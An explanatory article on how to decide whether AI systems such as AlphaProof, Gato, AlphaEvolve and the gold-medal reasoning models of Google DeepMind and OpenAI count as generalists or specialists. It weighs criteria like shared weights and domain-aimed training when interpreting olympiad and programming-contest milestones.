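# Generalist or specialist: criteria for classing AI systems when reading their milestones

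## Why it matters whether a milestone belongs to a generalist or a specialist

In artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is a publicly reported result, such as a medal score or a new algorithm, that people take as a sign of how far the field has come. Some milestones come from specialists, which are systems that handle a single kind of task, and others come from generalists, which handle many kinds. Writers on AI have long called these systems "narrow" and "general", and how they read a result depends a good deal on which kind of system they think produced it. However, they use different tests to classify systems, and the tests give conflicting results for some of the best-known ones.

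The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for pre-university students, provides a clear pair of cases. Contestants attempt six problems worth 7 points each, for a total of 42. In 2024, two systems from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored 28 between them: AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2, which solves geometry problems. That score was at the top of the silver-medal range, one point below gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). In 2025, the laboratory instead used a version of Gemini, the language model that also powers Google's chatbot. It scored 35, enough for gold, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also used a language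 model, which solved five of the six problems, according to a statement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei reproduced in software developer Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

The 2024 and 2025 results differ by seven points, the value of one olympiad problem, but the systems behind them differ far more. AlphaProof only proves or disproves mathematical statements, while Gemini models also draft letters, translate and write code. What can a reader conclude from each score about how AI performs on other tasks, and about how fast AI is improving?

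### What each kind of result is evidence for

Chess and Go programs are the specialists most people know. The best of them beat every human, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) observes in *Keep the Future Human* that a top chess program "will not generally do anything but play chess", so its victories don't show whether any computer can read a contract.

A specialist system's victory does show how much focused effort can achieve in one field. Aguirre argues that for almost any discrete, well-defined task, developers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. That is a bold generalisation, and it depends heavily on the task being discrete and well-defined. But if it is roughly right, a new specialist milestone mainly confirms that a known method works and shows how much effort it takes in one more field.

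Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that AlphaProof was trained on around 80 million formal problems, with a main training phase equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. They say that "domain-specific training" on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups, and that the system has succeeded mainly in competition mathematics. Someone interested in medical diagnosis therefore learns rather little from the 28 points. A laboratory would first have to decide to work on diagnosis, spend a comparable amount, and find some equivalent of the automatic proof-checking that made the training possible, which most fields lack.

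A generalist's result, like a specialist's, shows what a laboratory can achieve in the milestone's field, but people also offer it as evidence about fields nobody aimed at. OpenAI did so openly in 2025, in an announcement that a commenter quotes on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The company stressed that its result came from "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system" (LLM stands for large language model) and presented the work as part of its main push towards general intelligence.

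The developers improved their model by methods that are not specific to mathematics, and it then got much better at olympiad problems, which demand long and careful reasoning. Other work demands such reasoning too, so the argument is that the same methods should bring gains there, including in areas where nobody has yet measured them. There is some precedent for unexpected gains. Aguirre points out that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to generate text, developed many abilities its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

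The argument could fail in two ways. The developers may have aimed some of the training at mathematics after all, in which case the result is closer to a demonstration of what targeted training can achieve. Or these methods may work unusually well in mathematics, because right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart there than in, say, management. Both objections leave the score intact but affect how far a reader can generalize from it, so a dispute over whether a system "really" counts as a generalist is usually also about what its results imply.

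The speed of progress is even easier to misread when specialists and generalists are plotted together. The IMO score of 28 in 2024 came from a specialist and the 35 in 2025 from language models, which had started much lower, so the one-problem gain between them understates how much language models improved. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave separate baselines in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. It credited the "specialized" AlphaProof with four of six problems at the 2024 IMO, and the best general-purpose LLMs with two of six on a similar American contest in 2025.

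Publicly available language models did badly on the 2025 IMO problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that none reached even a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 13 points, and no other model averaged above 7. The unreleased models at Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 22 points higher than the best public model. Some of that gap may reflect longer thinking. Hsu, a member of OpenAI's olympiad team, told Scientific American that letting the model work for hours brought surprising gains late in the project. The gap also surprised people close to the subject. Hubert and colleagues, whose paper came out in November 2025, still described the IMO as "out of reach for current LLMs". This was presumably true when they wrote it, but it was about four months out of date by publication.

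So the seven-point rise measures neither the pace of specialists nor the pace of language models. And classing the systems correctly doesn't make a contest a good measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the language models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Without problems of intermediate difficulty, the contest couldn't show a moderate gain by any system.

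By the summer of 2026, the score no longer distinguished the leading systems. The journalist Richard Chen reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored 42 out of 42 with its model dots-note-3.0. Huawei also claimed full marks. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the investor Deedy Das then gave the questions to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported that each scored 42. His test was private, so it deserves less trust than official grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks that year. Still, a reader who sees only "42 out of 42" can no longer infer much about the system that earned it without knowing how that system works.

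### The basic terms

Most modern AI systems are built on neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, a little at a time, until the network scores well on its training task. One saved set of weights is a checkpoint. A large language model (LLM) is a network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. Aguirre thinks this training yields a surprisingly general system, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities. On this view, it is misleading to call LLMs narrow, as some people do, on the ground that predicting words is a single task.

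In reinforcement learning (RL), a network makes many attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reasoning model is an LLM trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples.

Lean is a formal language and a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Formalization is the translation of a problem from ordinary language into Lean or a similar language. A symbolic engine is hand-written software that derives conclusions by fixed rules. AlphaGeometry 2 combines one with a language model.

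An evaluator is a program that scores candidate solutions, for instance by running a proposed algorithm and counting its steps. The scaffold, or harness, is all the code, prompts and tools around a model that turn its outputs into a finished result. It can be very simple. In one of Aguirre's examples, one copy of a model checks the work of another.

### Three kinds of system

AlphaProof takes a mathematical statement in Lean and returns a proof or disproof that Lean has checked. Google DeepMind modeled it on AlphaZero, its earlier program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof doesn't take olympiad problems in their printed form, so in 2024 experts translated them into Lean by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem.

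AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, an evaluator and usually a description of the goal. Gemini models propose changes, and the evaluator's scores guide which ones to build on. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. They also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

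The effort that users put into AlphaEvolve varies widely. Google DeepMind says that its team set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with the system, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it towards valid solutions. The user typically provides the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and it can range from a few lines of code to a research project.

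Reasoning models, built by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and other companies, take questions and return answers in ordinary language. A user can give one an olympiad problem and then a question about tax law, changing only the text. These models have come to spend longer on a problem before answering. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, says that o1 thought for seconds and the 2025 olympiad model for hours.

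### Five criteria

People already attach labels to these systems with some confidence. Epoch AI calls AlphaProof specialized, and The Decoder contrasts AlphaGeometry, "built specifically for math", with OpenAI's general-purpose model. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve general-purpose, though they restrict it to problems whose solutions a machine can grade. Aguirre files chess programs under narrow AI but lists MuZero, a DeepMind program known for playing board and video games, as general-purpose, in the same row as GPT-4. It's hard to find one test that yields all of these labels. Five are in play:

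1. A system is a generalist if one set of weights performs many kinds of task.
2. A system is a generalist if nobody trained it specially for the field in which it reached the milestone.
3. A system is a generalist if it takes problems in the form in which people pose them, with no human translating them first.
4. A system is a generalist if it works without a hand-built engine that does the field's reasoning by fixed rules.
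5. A system is a generalist if it performs well across many kinds of task, whatever is inside it.

Readers can combine several criteria. Aguirre's definition of narrow AI does this: developers deliberately train it for a particular task or small set of tasks, they must retrain it for new ones, and its capabilities are narrow. A strict reader could require a generalist to pass all five tests, while a lenient one could accept any two. The choice matters most for systems with mixed features. For example, AlphaEvolve accepts a goal described in plain English, which suggests a generalist, but it can't start without an evaluator written in code.

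Each test can also be a matter of degree. A human translator may retype a formula or spend a day reformulating the whole problem. A hand-built engine may do most of the reasoning or only a small part of it. Breadth depends on how many tasks one counts and how different they are. The amount of special training also varies. Luong and Lockhart mention that their olympiad version of Gemini got extra theorem-proving data, but as far as anyone outside Google can tell, this may be far less than AlphaProof's 80 million formal problems.

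## The criterion of one set of weights for many tasks

A laboratory with separate networks for chess, translation and proof-writing can report strong results in all three fields without having built a generalist system. The simplest test is whether one set of weights produced all the results, with no retraining in between.

The argument for this criterion is that a network has a fixed number of weights, and training that improves it at one task can make it worse at others. A network that only plays chess can devote every weight to chess, so its strength doesn't show how well it would play if it also had to translate letters. When a single checkpoint does both, its chess score already reflects any loss from keeping the other skill, so a reader knows that the developers didn't achieve the score by giving up everything else.

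The criterion also leaves little to interpretation. Two results either came from the same saved file of weights or they didn't, and nobody has to guess what the developers intended. In practice, though, only the laboratory can inspect the file, which matters a good deal for the olympiad models.

### Gato

The standard example is Gato, a network DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built to show that one set of weights could cover hundreds of tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained it on 604 tasks. It has about 1.2 billion weights, few enough for it to control a robot arm in real time. With the same weights, it plays Atari games, captions photographs, chats and stacks colored blocks.

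Gato can do this because its developers turned every kind of data into tokens, the numbered units in which language models read and write. Text became fragments of words, images became small square patches, and button presses became integers. The developers divided the range of continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint, into 1,024 steps and numbered each step. The network then learned to predict the next token in a sequence, whether that token was part of a sentence or part of a movement. To indicate the game or robot task, the developers started the sequence with a recording of a successful attempt.

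Gato scored at least half as well as a task-specific expert on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where random behavior counts as zero. It was weaker at conversation, where its replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size on 51 Atari games alone, it beat the average human on 44. The comparison is imperfect because Atari games supplied only about a tenth of Gato's training sequences, but less practice at each task is one of the drawbacks of sharing weights. The researchers think a larger Gato might do better, and they kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time. Still, at this size, a given Atari score was harder to reach with shared weights than with dedicated ones, as one would expect if sharing weights makes it harder to do well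 at each task.

The count of 604 tasks overstates their variety, because 254 of them take place in DM Lab, a single family of three-dimensional game worlds. The range of tasks, from controlling joysticks to writing captions, is better evidence of breadth than the count.

### One method, many networks

Some of DeepMind's earlier programs were general in that they used one algorithm for many games. AlphaZero learned three board games this way, and its successor MuZero added Atari games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays chess can't play Go. Reed and colleagues stress the difference between reusing one design across tasks and using one network with the same weights for all of them, and they cite MuZero as an example of reusing only the design.

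A general method is still worth knowing about. Hubert and colleagues note that systems in the AlphaZero family have since optimized quantum dynamics and found faster ways to sort lists and multiply matrices. But a laboratory with such a method must train a new system for each new task.

Aguirre similarly treats the need for retraining as a mark of narrow AI, and adds that general-purpose systems can learn new tasks while in use. AlphaZero and MuZero both need retraining for each game, so it's hard to see why he lists MuZero beside GPT-4, unless he is classing the algorithm rather than the trained networks.

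His test is stricter than a demand for shared weights, and Gato passes only the weaker one. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data to see how well the network could learn them. Ideally, they would have put demonstrations of the new task in the prompt, but the network couldn't read enough tokens at once for that to work. They therefore fine-tuned it, training the weights a little further on examples of the new task. Gato thus has one set of weights for 604 tasks but needs a new set for the next one. Today's language models handle new tasks much better, since a user can often describe one in a sentence and get a usable result from unchanged weights. That ability matters more than the number of tasks on the developers' list to a reader who wants to know what a system will do beyond that list.

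### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

AlphaProof is built around a proof network of 3 billion weights, more than twice as many as Gato has. The network takes as input the current state of a Lean proof, meaning the facts available so far and the goals that remain. It produces a list of tactics, which are small commands that move the proof forward, and an estimate of how many steps are left. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and uses the estimates to decide which lines of proof to pursue.

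The network's developers first trained it to predict text, much as an LLM is trained, making roughly 50 passes over about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical writing. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs, and finally by reinforcement learning. The resulting weights handle algebra, number theory and combinatorics. AlphaGeometry 2 handled Olympiad geometry because Lean's library lacked the concepts needed to state many of the problems.

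AlphaProof's network does the same job in all three subjects, though a mathematician might regard them as quite different kinds of work. It receives both an inequality and a counting problem as Lean text and has to supply the next tactic. The trained network can't explain its proof in English or answer a question about chemistry. Algebra and combinatorics are therefore closer to the openings and endgames of chess than to Gato's captioning and robot-arm control, and AlphaProof is a specialist by this criterion.

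Other networks did the work that the proof network couldn't. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned for the purpose, translated the training problems into Lean. Gemini also wrote variants of hard problems. At the 2024 olympiad, the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers for the problems that required a specific answer, and the proof network refuted many of the wrong ones.

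Even the proof network didn't remain a single set of weights. For the hardest problems, the developers copy it and train the copy further on variants of the problem. All three problems that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 olympiad needed this extra training. On 258 past olympiad problems, the original network solved 43.7% with 12 chip-hours of search per problem, and the further-trained copies solved 58.3% with far more computing. Hubert and colleagues call the original network a "generalist" and the copy a "specialist", but they mean a generalist within formal mathematics.

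AlphaEvolve meets this criterion because it uses Gemini models without retraining them, although the credit belongs to Gemini's weights rather than to the program around them.

### Is the medal winner the model people use?

By this criterion, a medal won by a reasoning model counts as a generalist's achievement only if the same checkpoint also does other work. Being able to ask the same chatbot for a proof and a cover letter doesn't show this, because a product name can cover many checkpoints.

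Google's case is unclear, because the extra training that Luong and Lockhart mention went into the version of Gemini that won gold. When Google released its Deep Think mode to subscribers that August, Google's Logan Kilpatrick first announced it as the model that had won the medal. His correction, which Willison (2025) reproduces, called the release "a variation of our IMO gold model" that was faster and better suited to daily use. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* also uses the word "variation", and reports that the gold-medal model takes hours over complex problems, while the released version reached only bronze level on the 2025 olympiad in internal tests. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

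Neither statement makes clear whether the two versions have the same weights. The released one could be the same checkpoint with less time to think, which might by itself explain the drop from gold to bronze, or Google could have trained it separately. The evidence of breadth comes from the released version of Deep Think, for which Google reports leading scores on a programming benchmark and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* also covers the released version, and warns readers that it isn't the model that won gold. These results therefore don't establish that the weights that won gold also perform well on many other tasks.

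OpenAI has made a stronger claim about the system it entered later that summer in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high school students. The system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports Noam Brown's account that the system's best model was the one that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Brown, the team had found in its evaluations that the model was also strong in other areas, such as programming, and used it without modification. A year earlier, OpenAI had heavily fine-tuned a model for the same contest, surrounded it with elaborate code, and placed in the 49th percentile.

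The reported use of the IMO checkpoint at the IOI is the sort of evidence this criterion calls for, since it concerns one checkpoint in two contests with no training in between. But the claim rests on the word of a researcher at the company, and the IOI system combined several models, so the score can't be credited to the IMO checkpoint alone. Contest programming is also similar to contest mathematics. Both consist of short, self-contained problems with definite standards of success, and together they cover a much narrower range than Gato's mixture of tasks.

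The evidence for a single set of weights is weaker for a third contest, the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in September 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* says that the same models had already won gold at the two olympiads. But OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, mentions only GPT-5 and "an experimental reasoning model", and says that the company trained no model specifically for the ICPC. His colleague Jakub Pachocki credits the summer's results to "a family of general reasoning models", which means more than one checkpoint. The experimental model may well be the one from the IMO, but these statements don't establish that.

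GPT-5's part in the ICPC result is arguably better evidence than the perfect score. It answered 11 of the 12 problems correctly, and it was already a public product that people used for many kinds of work. But the experimental model chose which solutions to submit, so GPT-5 might have done worse alone.

OpenAI's best-known claims about its IMO result concern the method, not the weights. In his announcement, which Willison quotes, Alexander Wei credits advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and in giving models more computing time per problem. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown similarly says that the team wanted techniques it could use in other systems, and contrasts the project with his earlier work on AI for poker and the board game Diplomacy, which took years. AlphaZero's developers could have said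 much the same of their algorithm, and a general method can still produce a checkpoint that does little besides mathematics.

The interview also suggests that the IMO checkpoint lacked at least one ordinary skill. Wei calls the style of its proofs "a little atrocious" and says the team hadn't prioritized readability, though it knew how to improve it. Brown recalls that they considered posting ChatGPT's rewrites but published the originals. The checkpoint was probably worse at writing for people than ChatGPT, which OpenAI was already selling.

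### What shared weights can hide

A shared checkpoint doesn't show where its skills came from. Reed and colleagues taught Gato to play Atari by training it to imitate recordings of specialist agents, which had learned by reinforcement learning. They applied the same approach, known as distillation, to Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated robot tasks. They trained 50 separate experts and combined the experts' recorded experience into one small network, which succeeded 96.6% of the time.

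*RoboCat* (2023) describes a network that controls several kinds of robot and is trained in a cycle. The developers fine-tune the current generalist on a new task, use the fine-tuned version to generate more data, and add that data to the training set for the next generalist. Each real-robot task used for fine-tuning took between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations. The full agent trained on 240 tasks, some of which came from this cycle.

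A laboratory could likewise build a specialist prover for olympiad mathematics at great expense, have another model put the proofs into ordinary language, and train a chatbot on the results. If the chatbot kept its other skills, it would meet the criterion, and its users would lose nothing. But its olympiad medal would be no better a guide to AI in medicine or law than AlphaProof's score was.

Skills in a shared network can help one another, which a defender of the criterion might cite in its favor, but Gato's results are mixed, so a reader can't assume that they do. In the most favorable experiment, the researchers collected 500 demonstrations of a robot stacking a blue block on a green one. A network that started from scratch managed one stable stack in 200 attempts. Gato, after fine-tuning on the demonstrations and some simulated ones, succeeded 60% of the time, although its earlier robot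 data had shown only red on blue. In the Atari game Boxing, however, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones. Earlier training on text and images alone also made a network worse at a simulated assembly task.

It's also unclear what counts as one set of weights, since fine-tuning changes them, sometimes only slightly. Two possible rules both have drawbacks. If any change creates a new set, a company that updates its chatbot every month has a new system every month, and a model given a few hours of extra training on proofs is a different system from the original. If sharing a common ancestor is enough to make two models the same system, the Gemini that translated AlphaProof's training problems is the same system as the Gemini chatbot.

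Readers care about shared weights because they want to exclude skills that developers gained by weakening others. A tester can check for this directly by giving the medal-winning checkpoint the tasks that related models do well. If it still translates, drafts letters and writes code about as well as they do, the extra training did not weaken any important skill, and small differences between the weights don't matter. OpenAI reportedly ran evaluations of this kind before the IOI, at least for programming. Google could publish its gold-medal Gemini's scores on the benchmarks it chose for the released version.

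## The criterion of no training aimed at the domain

By this criterion, a system that reaches a milestone is a generalist if nobody aimed its training at the milestone's field. Developers aim training at a field when they choose data or rewards in order to make the system better at it. A model that saw some geometry while training on a large part of the internet can still count as a generalist. To apply the criterion, a reader needs to know what the developers trained the model on, because a model can keep all its everyday skills and still have won its medal because of training in olympiad mathematics.

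OpenAI described its 2025 gold medal in nearly these terms. In the announcement that Willison quotes, Alexander Wei denied using any "narrow, task-specific methodology". Noam Brown added that "this isn't an IMO-specific model". Their colleague Sheryl Hsu told Sequoia Capital there was "nothing that's very bespoke to IMO" in the work. The core team had three members. Wei said the ideas had started coming together about six months earlier, and the push for that year's contest took only a couple of months.

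The model worked under exam conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or tools. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medalists hired by OpenAI graded each proof and had to agree on the score.

### Why it matters where the skill came from

Developers aim training at fields where they have good data and can measure success, so even if such training produces a good result, AI might be good only at fields of that kind. If a model becomes excellent at olympiad problems without training aimed at them, then something in its training that wasn't specific to mathematics produced the skill, and other fields probably benefited too.

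OpenAI's team had a more specific reason to expect wider gains. Earlier RL relied heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as the problems on AIME, an American contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. An olympiad proof runs to pages, and Brown says experts take hours to grade one. He credits the result to new techniques for such hard-to-verify tasks. Most professional work is also hard to verify, so a training method that works for proofs might also work for legal arguments or research plans. Wei said the team worked in ordinary language rather than Lean partly because people can reason informally about far more of the world than they can formalize.

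However, as with shared weights, a claim about the method does little to show whether a system meets the criterion. RL needs problems and a way of scoring attempts, and people choose both, so a reader needs to know which problems the model practiced on.

### AlphaProof's training

Hubert and colleagues describe in detail how AlphaProof was trained to prove theorems. They turned theorem-proving in Lean into something like a board game for one player, in which the current state of the proof is the position and each tactic is a move. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, only the longest branch counts. A proof that uses four tactics and then splits into branches of three and six scores −10, not −13. This rule encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of about equal difficulty.

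The main training phase repeated one cycle for about a million steps:

1. A program called the matchmaker picks a statement from the stock of about 80 million formal problems and decides at random whether the system should try to prove or disprove it. It favors new problems and those that the system solves only some of the time.
2. The system searches until it finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, or until its computing budget runs out. The budget grows after failures.
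3. The developers' software discards the failed attempts and trains the network on the successful ones, so that it proposes the winning tactics more readily and estimates the remaining distance better. A tenth of the training examples still come from proofs by humans.

This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one Google AI chip running for a day), and translating the problems into Lean took about 100,000 more.

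The states, moves and rewards all belong to formal proof. The developers had first trained the network to predict code and mathematical text, but they left out all Lean code, partly to keep the network from memorizing proofs of the test problems. It presumably couldn't have proved anything in Lean before the training aimed at formal proof, so its whole score comes from that training.

For the hardest problems, the developers narrowed the training further, to one problem at a time. In test-time RL, Gemini receives a problem in Lean, along with some examples from a set of 791 that show how to vary a problem, and writes variants of it. Some are simpler or more general, while others isolate a step that a proof might need. Another program systematically changes the problem's assumptions and goals. The most promising variants then serve as starting points for more, over up to 15 rounds. This produces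 hundreds of thousands of variants, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on them and on the original problem by the same cycle as before. Each of the three problems that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 olympiad took two to three days of test-time RL.

On formal-imo, a set of 258 past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two TPU-minutes of search per problem and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours. Test-time RL raised this to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% with 500. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 problems used 129,000 TPU-days in total, more than the entire main training phase. Nine-tenths of that computing went to the final 4.4 percentage points, or roughly 11 problems.

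Even within competition mathematics, the training didn't help evenly. With test-time RL, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Specialization may not explain the gap, because Wei told Sequoia Capital that language models are also weak at hard combinatorics, and the problem that OpenAI's model failed in 2025 was a hard combinatorics problem.

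### Google's gold-medal Gemini

Google's 2025 result is harder to class. The system was a version of Gemini in Deep Think mode, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, and it finished within the contest's time limit. Luong and Lockhart disclose three kinds of preparation. Google trained this version with new RL techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It also gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on approaching IMO problems to its instructions.

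The RL clearly counts as aimed training, at least the part that used theorem-proving data. The hints do not count, since they didn't change the weights, though a strict contest official might object to them on other grounds. It is unclear whether the collection of solutions counts. "Access" suggests that the model could consult it while working, but Google may also have trained the model on it.

Luong and Lockhart don't give the size of any of this, but their acknowledgements offer a clue. They thank 50 named experts for providing data and evaluations, which suggests that the result didn't come from general reasoning ability alone, although some of those experts may only have graded practice proofs. Still, Google added to a model that was already good at many things, whereas AlphaProof's developers took a network pretrained on code and mathematics and then trained it only on Lean.

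### Does any reasoning model pass?

A strict reader would fail any system whose developers had chosen training material to improve its mathematics. Hardly any reasoning model would then pass for a mathematical milestone, or for a programming one if the same rule applied to code. Mathematics and code are widely used in RL because computers can check many of the answers. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run programs, and reported that o1 got better at competition mathematics with more RL compute.

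The model that won gold in 2025 was also trained on mathematical data. In a public statement that July, Brown wrote that the preceding months of progress had involved "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data", which would go into future models as well. His colleague Jerry Tworek wrote that the company had done "very little IMO-specific work". Both statements can be true, because training can be aimed at mathematics without being aimed at the olympiad.

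So the classification depends on how widely one draws the domain. OpenAI mostly denied training for the contest, which leaves room for a great deal of other mathematical training. The same denials would be fairly accurate for AlphaProof, whose developers trained it on many kinds of formal problems. It also solved 56.1% of a set of problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, but nobody would call it a generalist for that. A reader who wants to know about AI in medicine should draw the domain at least as widely as mathematics, because gains from practicing mathematics in general are no more surprising than gains from practicing for the IMO.

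OpenAI's public statements leave out most of what a reader would need. They don't disclose the amount of mathematical data or its share of the training data, whether it included past olympiad problems with model solutions, or how the company scored proofs during training when no program could check them. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team probably couldn't go into much detail about how it ran many copies of the model in parallel. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any AI system's result in the contest unless its makers had disclosed their methods beforehand. He was mainly concerned with the exam conditions, but the case for disclosing the training is at least as good, since outsiders are even less likely to be able to reconstruct it.

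The company has since made the same kind of claim about original research. In 2026, it announced that an internal model had disproved a long-standing belief about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model "rather than from a system trained specifically for mathematics", and adds that nobody had targeted the model at this problem. External mathematicians checked the proof but could not check the claim about the model's training, which again allows for any amount of mathematics in the training data.

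Human contestants show that some aimed training is compatible with being a generalist, so the amount matters. They practice olympiad problems for years, and nobody concludes that they are good for nothing else. A defender of the reasoning models can argue that the strict test is absurd because these contestants would fail it. That is correct about people. But a gold medalist's score is evidence of her wider abilities only because we know a lot about how mathematical talent relates to other talents in humans, and nobody has comparable experience with AI models.

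### From o1-ioi to o3

The comparison people most often cite in favor of general training comes from programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which Wei co-authored, compares o1, its successor o3, and o1-ioi, the fine-tuned version of o1 that OpenAI entered in the 2024 IOI.

OpenAI made o1-ioi by resuming o1's RL with an emphasis on difficult programming problems and teaching the model the IOI's submission format. It then built a procedure for choosing what to submit. The procedure split each contest problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. It grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, which the model had also written, and ranked the groups by a formula the team had tuned on earlier IOI problems. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

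With o3, OpenAI dropped nearly all of that. The model received the whole problem, and the team submitted the 50 answers, out of 1,024, on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check its work. For example, it would write a slow but obviously correct program and compare that program's outputs with those of the fast program to be submitted.

The results below include ratings on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests. The IOI score is out of 600, and the threshold for a gold medal is about 360.

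| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 156 (random choice of submissions) |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, just enough for gold. It could often write a good program but couldn't select it from among its attempts.

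*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows that o3 did better than o1-ioi without a hand-designed selection procedure, but not that it did so without training aimed at programming. People sometimes summarize this as a general model beating a specialized one, which goes further than the evidence. OpenAI says o3 was "further trained with RL" and with much more computing than o1, but doesn't say what share of that training was code, so o3 may have been trained on more programming than o1-ioi was. The IOI comparison was also retrospective, and it used a later version of o3 than the CodeForces comparison, with more recent training data. OpenAI says that data ended before the contest.

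The figures for o1-ioi are more useful because they separate the effects of training and selection. Extra training on coding raised o1's rating by 134 points, and the selection procedure added 407. Most of the gain from specialization therefore came from the scaffold, which this criterion doesn't cover.

### What followed in programming contests

By the 2025 IOI, OpenAI no longer trained a model for the contest, but other researchers still used hand-designed procedures. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on that year's problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published. They generated many programs, grouped them by behavior and ranked the groups, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. They also complain that companies claiming gold at the IOI had often not disclosed their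 methods.

Much of the same team, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, then published the amounts, which OpenAI hasn't done. For *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from programming websites, and removed those they wanted to use as tests. They had another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write out reasoned solutions, and trained two of NVIDIA's general models to imitate those solutions.

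The smaller model, Nano, made three training passes over 1.2 million of these solutions. Its average score on the 2025 IOI problems, with one attempt at each, rose from 130 to 280 out of 600. RL on 2,847 problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 otherwise, added 11 points. The larger model, Ultra, started at about 273 and reached 304 after one pass through 477,642 solutions, with no further RL.

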